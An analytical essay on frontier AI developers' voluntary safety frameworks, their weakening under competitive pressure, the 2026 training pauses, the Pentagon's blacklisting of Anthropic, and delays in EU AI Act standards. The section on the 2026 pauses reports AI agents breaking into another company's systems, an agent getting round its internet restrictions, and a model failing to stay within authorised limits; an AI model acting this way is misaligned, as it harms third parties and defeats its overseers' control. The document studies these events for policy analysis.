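Frontier developers have made voluntary safety commitments, but they owe nobody compensation if they break them. The commitments are set out in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's came first, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Each company writes its own framework, tests its own models against it, decides whether they pass, and can change the text. A framework is hardest to keep to when compliance has become expensive and a rival isn't taking the same precautions.

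### A promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level had its own security and deployment requirements. Anthropic pledged to stop training or delay release if it became able to build more capable models faster than it could meet their requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies, describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

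Anthropic planned to test for the next level's dangerous capabilities every three months, and whenever effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached those capabilities. If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop until they were, unless closer analysis showed that the test had been too cautious. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

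Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could not use a rival's dangerous model to justify a dangerous one of its own. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure the risk of its models against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules. But the commitment depended on the board, which could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

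In the two-developer tables, this amounts to A announcing that it will test no matter what B does. That would be enough to get B to test too in an assurance game, provided B believed it, but in a prisoner's dilemma B would still rush.

By May 2025 Anthropic had begun to hedge its pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required it to pause training a model that needed stronger security than the company had in place and, as a last resort, to delete the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. But another footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a different developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, the same argument the 2023 footnote had rejected. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level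 of risk and press the US government to regulate.

### What remains in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic also promises a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

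An appendix lists what Anthropic will still do in response to competitors.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
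| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Developers are most tempted to cut back on safety in that situation, and Anthropic no longer promises to delay anything when it arises. It does promise to make its decision visible. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that other developers impose anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to bring about regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve.

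The two commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0 this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not trigger either commitment unless it also met this test. Anthropic has since revised the test twice. Under July's version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic now measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, which is probably a higher bar than the 2018 to 2024 average. AI speedups that only offset a slowdown from other causes don't count.

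Anthropic's explanation, that the start of dramatic self-improvement has proved hard to define, is believable. Still, the company that would have to pause also changes the threshold for pausing. In April it did add a clarification that it may also pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so. Rivals can't plan around this because it is only a statement of intent.

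### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, a term Askell and colleagues also used. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

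In the game in the first table, a developer that tests alone only loses money. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would also make the world less safe. That could be true if having Anthropic at the frontier makes other developers more careful, and there is some evidence that it does, since rivals copied its framework and in some cases its filters for questions about biological weapons. But Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in believing that it should not pause. Its argument also leaves out how a pause might affect other developers and governments. In most versions of the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, fewer competitors meant less risk. Governments might also take notice if a leading developer stopped because it thought its next model was too dangerous.

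Some of Anthropic's other reasons would apply even if it had no rivals. It found that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. It also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by RAND, an American research institute, had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

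Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, because hardly anyone outside the company would have noticed. These difficulties need different remedies. The worry about careless competitors is the only one that calls for penalties. A standards body could reduce the ambiguity by defining shared tests, but it couldn't supply security that nobody knows how to build.

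The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. So it gave up the promise before keeping it had become very expensive. Askell and colleagues warned that distrust reinforces itself, and a rival that was unsure whether Anthropic would hold back now has more reason to think it won't. On the other hand, a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it during a crisis.

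Anthropic writes that third parties, rather than companies like itself, should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Until governments arrange this, it suggests that standards organisations and auditors could do some of this through voluntary arrangements.

### What happens if a rival defects

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The provision drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

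The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer, with no triggering event or procedure like OpenAI's. Google recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and says they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It also says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's default is to keep its safeguards until somebody defects, whereas Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors begins only once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. That condition is hard to meet. If each of five competitors independently has a 90 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all five are is only 59 per cent. OpenAI's default is the better starting point, which matters because the starting point in an assurance game can determine where everyone ends up.

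A clause like OpenAI's can also sustain cooperation, because it works as a threat. Suppose the developers play the prisoner's dilemma in the first table repeatedly, without knowing which round will be the last. A developer that starts rushing gains one point per round (4 instead of 3) until its rival responds in kind, and loses one point per round afterwards (2 instead of 3). If the response takes three rounds, rushing leaves the developer worse off only if the race lasts more than six. A quick and certain response is therefore a much better deterrent than a slow one. OpenAI has said only that it "may" respond, and only after careful confirmation, which makes it less likely to retaliate against a defection that never happened.

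The danger is that the clause lets developers relax their safeguards in response to a careless outsider who was never going to be deterred. Suppose an outsider's model creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 2 percentage points. Each could argue that its own addition was small beside the existing risk, but together they would raise the total to about 18 per cent. The condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk is weakest when the outsider is most dangerous, because everyone else's contribution then looks smallest. Each relaxed release could also give the next developer a reason to relax. A company must stay more protective than the developer it is responding to, which slows this down, but all four could still fall from far above the worst developer's level of protection to just above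 it without breaking their own policies.

### One capability, three sets of rules

These clauses assume that a company can tell whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable". Help with cyberattacks is a good test of this assumption because frontier models have recently become much better at providing it. The table uses OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

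| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | "High" if a model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws; "Critical" if it can, for example, develop new exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided | A model cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, or fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations | None |
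| **Tests** | Its own evaluations | Its own early-warning evaluations | No test tied to a cyber threshold |
| **Required safeguards** | At High, sufficient protection before release; at Critical, during development too | Security for the weights, and an approved argument for safety before general release | None tied to cyber capability |

Anthropic's position has changed the most. In 2023, it required experts to try to get dangerous cyber help out of any level 3 model before release. By May 2025, it listed cyber operations separately, among capabilities under "ongoing assessment", with neither a threshold nor required safeguards, partly because the same skills might prove useful for defence. The table of thresholds in version 3.0 has no entry for cyberattacks, and the policy's change log up to July 2026 doesn't record one being added. Anthropic has other policies on misuse, but its safety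 framework doesn't specify a level of cyber capability at which it must do more.

A hypothetical model might automatically find and exploit flaws in ordinary business software, but only halve the cost of a major attack and be unable to run a whole attack by itself. Under OpenAI's rules it would probably count as High, and OpenAI would need protection in place before releasing it. The model would fall short of both of Google's thresholds, and Anthropic has no threshold for it to reach. All three companies could follow their own policies and still release the same model with very different safeguards, so an outsider couldn't conclude from the differences that any of them had cheated.

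Checking one company against its own rules isn't much easier, because the frameworks don't specify which test results would put a model over a risk threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay, says the framework hardly discusses evaluations and calls the cyber thresholds a particular concern. The Decoder reported that an internal group advises OpenAI on whether its safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide. OpenAI has a second framework for its legal duties in California and Europe, which OpenAI says also covers cyber offence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same model could count as a catastrophic risk under one framework but not the other.

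### The pauses of 2026

So far this suggests that company policies are weak protection against a race. But in the second half of 2026, several developers held back models or stopped work on them without a standards body requiring it.

OpenAI did the most. On 7 August it paused internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, that didn't meet stricter security controls, after tests suggested that the model might reach the Critical cyber level, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, and it put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked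 startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, as saying that staff could not proceed until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

In September OpenAI paused again, stopping most training and tool use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to an agent that got round its internet restrictions on 20 September. An Associated Press report connected it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic, which had given up its pledge in February, halted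 its external cyber evaluations in the summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Amid calls for a joint slowdown, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that developers already have strong incentives to be careful. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A developer whose model causes serious damage can expect lawsuits, lost customers and hostile politicians. In terms of the tables, Zuckerberg is claiming that a developer that rushes alone gets less than 4. If it gets less than 3, the prisoner's dilemma disappears.

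If he is right, we would expect developers to sometimes hold back before anything has gone publicly wrong. Most of the 2026 pauses don't fit that prediction. OpenAI's August measures followed the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic's followed its discovery that its own models had breached outside organisations. OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were only a response to the incident and pointed to the growing capability of its models. That is plausible, because the same capabilities that cause incidents also trigger internal thresholds. In 2026 both happened within weeks of each other, so the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

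The August pause of work on Astra also suggests that the written policy had some effect. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it hadn't yet done when the 2025 version came out. OpenAI did stop some of the work, but it also began rewriting the framework, just as Anthropic had rewritten its own before reaching the higher levels. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and started a limited release two days later. The new safeguards may have been good enough, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide that.

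GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for Zuckerberg's position. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. But the decision came after a summer of damaging publicity, and OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its place in the market. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, because the customer who deploys it may lose data or money and will blame the seller. Private incentives should work well for faults of this kind, but much less well when the victims are third parties, as Hugging Face was, or when the damage is more than the developer could pay for.

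Other evidence about OpenAI is mixed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, a burden that a less careful rival could avoid. But *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the incident, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team still exists. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to public release, but this is again a company's account of its own precautions.

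The pauses show that companies can stop, but they look more like restraint after public incidents than proof that private incentives are enough. Anthropic had argued in February that a developer that paused alone could fall behind and lose its influence. OpenAI's two-week pause in August evidently didn't have that effect, though a year-long pause might. Meta's delay is harder to interpret, because a company that is late with a model for any reason would rather call it caution, and outsiders can't check.

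## A military customer that rejects safety limits: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Pressure to drop a safeguard can come from customers as well as rivals. A customer that objects to a safeguard can take its business elsewhere. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove the last two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department barred it from military work.

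### From contract to blacklist

According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to four American AI companies in July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had cleared Anthropic for classified work after vetting it for 18 months. Judge Rita Lin included this history among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

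Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had bought Claude on those terms. In autumn 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

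Anthropic opposed using Claude in autonomous weapons because it considered the model too unreliable, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. It opposed using Claude for mass surveillance because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still do harm. Better testing could in principle settle the disagreement about weapons, but not the one about surveillance, which is about whether the law goes far enough.

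On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the safety limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Judge Lin later pointed out that using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

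Anthropic did not give in, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the department had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their AI in classified systems.

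Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. It won before Judge Lin in August, but in September the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
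| **Who can pose a risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Bad motive required** | Yes | No |
| **Why the department acted** | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Result** | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the contrast. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some requests, and the D.C. Circuit majority counted this as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas added that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law required malice too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's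 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The findings on motive are harder to reconcile. The department had been asking for the "all lawful uses" term for months, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view that this was a contract dispute. But a contract dispute doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, or why he attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. The department probably stopped buying Claude because Anthropic refused the term, and may have gone further out of anger at the criticism.

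Judge Lin's ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic outside their work for the department. The department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The designation stands unless the full D.C. Circuit intervenes. Anthropic asked that court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Such requests seldom succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation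 Upheld* (2026) gives this one better odds than usual because of the dissent and the California ruling.

### The Pentagon's case

The department's first argument is that suppliers should not have the authority to set military policy. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what those forces may lawfully do, while a supplier answers to its owners. If each supplier could add prohibitions, military policy would depend partly on who had won the contract, and the next supplier's principles might be much less attractive than Anthropic's. For example, a company could forbid the use of its model to defend an ally that its executives disliked.

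Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation might then have to wait for the company's answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has replied that the limits concern "high-level usage areas" and leave operational decisions to the military, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Both descriptions could be accurate. The military can follow a general prohibition without calling the company, but if it wants an exception, somebody has to decide whether to grant one.

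The second argument is that a refusal at the wrong moment can get people killed. To a soldier who depends on a model, even a principled refusal is a malfunction. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and make important operations fail. This argument grew stronger when the United States went to war with Iran within days of the dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that in April the same court had declined to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to manage the department's AI supply during a conflict.

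The evidence that Claude would fail in this way is weak. The D.C. Circuit cited Claude's past refusals of tasks from government users and a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation. But the refusals that Judge Lin described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a comment to a software contractor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts, and it can't change or switch off a model once the department has it.

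The department has a better argument about future models. Anthropic trains values into Claude, nobody can list in advance every request a model will refuse, and a company that has announced its objections might train the next version to act on them. The majority considered this fear reasonable. But every developer trains its models to refuse some things, and the government's lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The unpredictability of refusals is a good reason for the department to test each new version thoroughly, whoever supplies it, but less clearly a reason to exclude one company.

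The argument about authority justifies buying from another supplier, and neither Anthropic nor Judge Lin disputed that. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. Lawfare argued that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor. But besides ending the department's own purchase, the designation affected companies that wanted to use Claude in their work for the department.

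### Five suppliers and one buyer

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. A buyer that wants to remove a limit needs only one willing supplier whose product is good enough.

Suppose five suppliers could do the work, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding a particular limit. The chance that all five hold it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The buyer therefore has about a two-in-three chance of finding a supplier that will drop the limit, even though each company would probably hold it.

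A supplier deciding whether to refuse should consider how likely its refusal is to matter. Its refusal prevents the use only if the other four suppliers also refuse.

| Chance that each supplier holds | All five hold | The other four hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 6% |
| 80% | 33% | 41% |
| 95% | 77% | 81% |

If a company thinks each competitor is as likely to yield as not, its refusal has only a 6 per cent chance of preventing anything. Adding suppliers lowers the chance that all of them refuse. If each is 80 per cent likely to refuse, that chance falls to 17 per cent with eight suppliers, the number in the May agreements.

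Real suppliers don't decide independently. If they share the same worries, or employ people who would object to the same contracts, they may all refuse or all accept, and the chance that all refuse could be close to 80 per cent. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in support of Anthropic, although employees don't sign the contracts. But suppliers also watch each other. Once one accepts, the others can't prevent the use by refusing, so they have less reason to refuse.

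Suppliers also differ in quality. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said they were "very close". Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April. A refusal by the best supplier therefore does hurt the buyer, at least until a competitor catches up.

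It is unclear how much the other suppliers conceded. In January, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, so the suppliers have probably agreed to that language. But OpenAI's February deal reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". A company can also accept the contract language and still supply a model that declines some requests.

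The contract itself was a small financial incentive. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, which was 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, then running at $14 billion a year. The punishment was potentially much larger. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it has an obvious reason to put the figure high in a lawsuit. Harris and Cho found some evidence that the financial effect might be modest, and by May Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year.

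Some of the public rewarded the refusal. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the day after the blacklisting, and some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT because of OpenAI's deal. A developer can therefore win back part of what it loses by refusing a government if it has a large consumer business, but not if it sells mainly to defence contractors.

### If every supplier held the same limit

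A standards body could give its members a common contract clause. The clause might rule out fully autonomous weapons until a model has passed an agreed reliability test, and define "mass surveillance" so that both sides know what is forbidden. Buyers could then no longer seek out the member with the fewest limits. Retaliation would also be harder. The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic with little loss because it had alternatives, but if it excluded every member it would lose most of the latest models, which Hegseth has ordered it to deploy within 30 days of their public release. The clause would not bind developers outside the body, and it could not restrict the use of a model that anyone can download and run.

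It might also fail if the buyer were willing to punish everyone who adopted it. The earlier assurance game shows why, if "testing" now means keeping the limit and "rushing" means dropping it. The payoffs were 3 each if both keep it and 2 each if both drop it. If only one drops it, that one gets 2.5 and the other gets 1.

If the buyer imposes a penalty of 0.75 on any developer that keeps the limit, each gets 2.25 when both keep it, and either can get 2.5 by dropping it alone. If the other has already dropped it, a developer gets 0.25 for keeping it and 2 for dropping it. The penalty therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. With a penalty above 1, both developers would do better if they dropped the limit together, so they would no longer have a common interest in keeping it.

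A standards body could respond by penalising developers that drop the limit. Keeping the limit would be the better choice whatever the other developer does only if this penalty exceeded the buyer's by more than 1, which in this example means a penalty above 1.75. Few private organisations could impose a penalty that much larger than the US government's.

The September ruling makes it easier for the department to punish companies for adopting a shared limit. Because the D.C. Circuit did not require malice on the company's part, the department could make much the same case against every company that adopted the clause. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection would also count as a supply-chain risk.

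Seventeen former national security officials made a similar objection in a brief supporting a rehearing, MeriTalk reported. The signatories served in administrations of both parties and include the former intelligence director Avril Haines and the former national security adviser Susan Rice. They argued that no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also warned that excluding Anthropic could deprive the government of useful technology, including Mythos. The incentive they describe is real, but one designation isn't enough evidence to judge how strongly other developers will respond to it. Their responses may also be hard to observe, because a company that leaves a limit out of its next contract has no reason to announce it.

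Congress could avoid much of this conflict by legislating. If it banned a particular kind of surveillance, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude that surveillance, whichever supplier the department chose. The department could no longer complain that unelected executives had written the rule. The department has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so such a law might restrict little that it plans to do. But the department might still object to losing the option, and Congress might take years to act.

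### Does the military ignore safety?

Critics can cite much of the January strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026). Hegseth told his staff in it that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum requires measures of deployment speed, usage, military effect and the "objectivity" of models, but its unclassified text does not require any measure of accidents or reliability. Hegseth later said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

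Hegseth accepted the risk knowingly, however. An army that fields a system too late may also lose lives, and he explicitly judged that danger to be greater. He may be wrong, and nobody can check his comparison because the memorandum estimates neither risk. The same reasoning leads developers in a race to cut their own precautions.

The department's practice looks more careful than its rhetoric. According to the evidence before Judge Lin, the department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone uses it operationally. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, so they are more independent than most tests that developers conduct under their own safety frameworks. However, they may not stay thorough if every new model has to be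 in service within 30 days.

The department has had written rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, and few civilian uses of AI face rules as strict. Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must show through realistic testing that a weapon works as intended against an adversary trying to defeat it. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them, though some defensive systems are exempt.

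But the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is also internal policy, so the department can rewrite it. Anthropic's contract clause differed mainly in that the department couldn't change it alone. Both sides agreed that an autonomous weapon has to be reliable but disagreed about who should judge whether it is.

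European law leaves that judgement to governments too. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, does not cover systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. This is mainly because national security remains the responsibility of the member states and the laws of war already govern the use of weapons. If somebody also uses a military system for a civilian purpose, the act applies to that use. The act therefore still applies to a developer that sells one model to both hospitals and armies, but it does not cover a purely military version.

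Little of this shows how carefully defence technology firms such as Anduril and Palantir work. Their military contracts are not evidence of negligence, since Anthropic also allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development while refusing to give way on autonomous weapons. Test results, accident records and officials' reasons for accepting or rejecting a system would be better evidence, but much of that material is classified or belongs to the customer. An outside inspector would need a security clearance to see it, and the government that buys the systems also decides who gets clearance.

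## Official standards that arrive late: the European AI Act

The European Union's rules for civilian AI are firmer than any company policy or supplier's contract. The AI Act creates legal duties backed by fines, but it leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies. A law can require a system to be accurate and secure, but engineers also need to know how accurate it must be and how to measure that. Most of the standards that should answer such questions were still unfinished in late 2026, more than three years after the European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked for them.

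### How a standard acquires legal force

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards organisation writes, at the Commission's request, to fill in the detail of a law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission first sends a request that identifies which legal requirements need a standard. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

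CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and they join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft the standards. When a draft is ready, the national bodies comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on it. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks whether it covers the law's requirements. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

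The citation gives the standard its legal force. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies can comply in some other way, but then they have to show that they meet the requirements themselves. This gives competitors a reason to settle on one definition of compliance even though nobody fines them for choosing another.

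### Requested dates and actual dates

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, while the act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and extended the deadline to August. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then only one of the standards had appeared in the Official Journal. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its systems.

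The table adds the adoption and citation dates from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, and catalogue entries for two CEN-CENELEC drafts, *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging.

| Standard | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality management** | Finished by April 2025, later August 2025 | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| **Cybersecurity** | Draft at enquiry by 27 August 2025 | At enquiry 7 May 2026, publication expected January 2027 |
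| **Logging** | Draft at enquiry by 12 February 2025 | At enquiry 28 May 2026, publication expected May 2027 |

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up delayed AI standards by allowing them to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, with comments left for the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The enquiry on the quality management standard was due to begin within weeks, but the standard wasn't adopted until July 2026.

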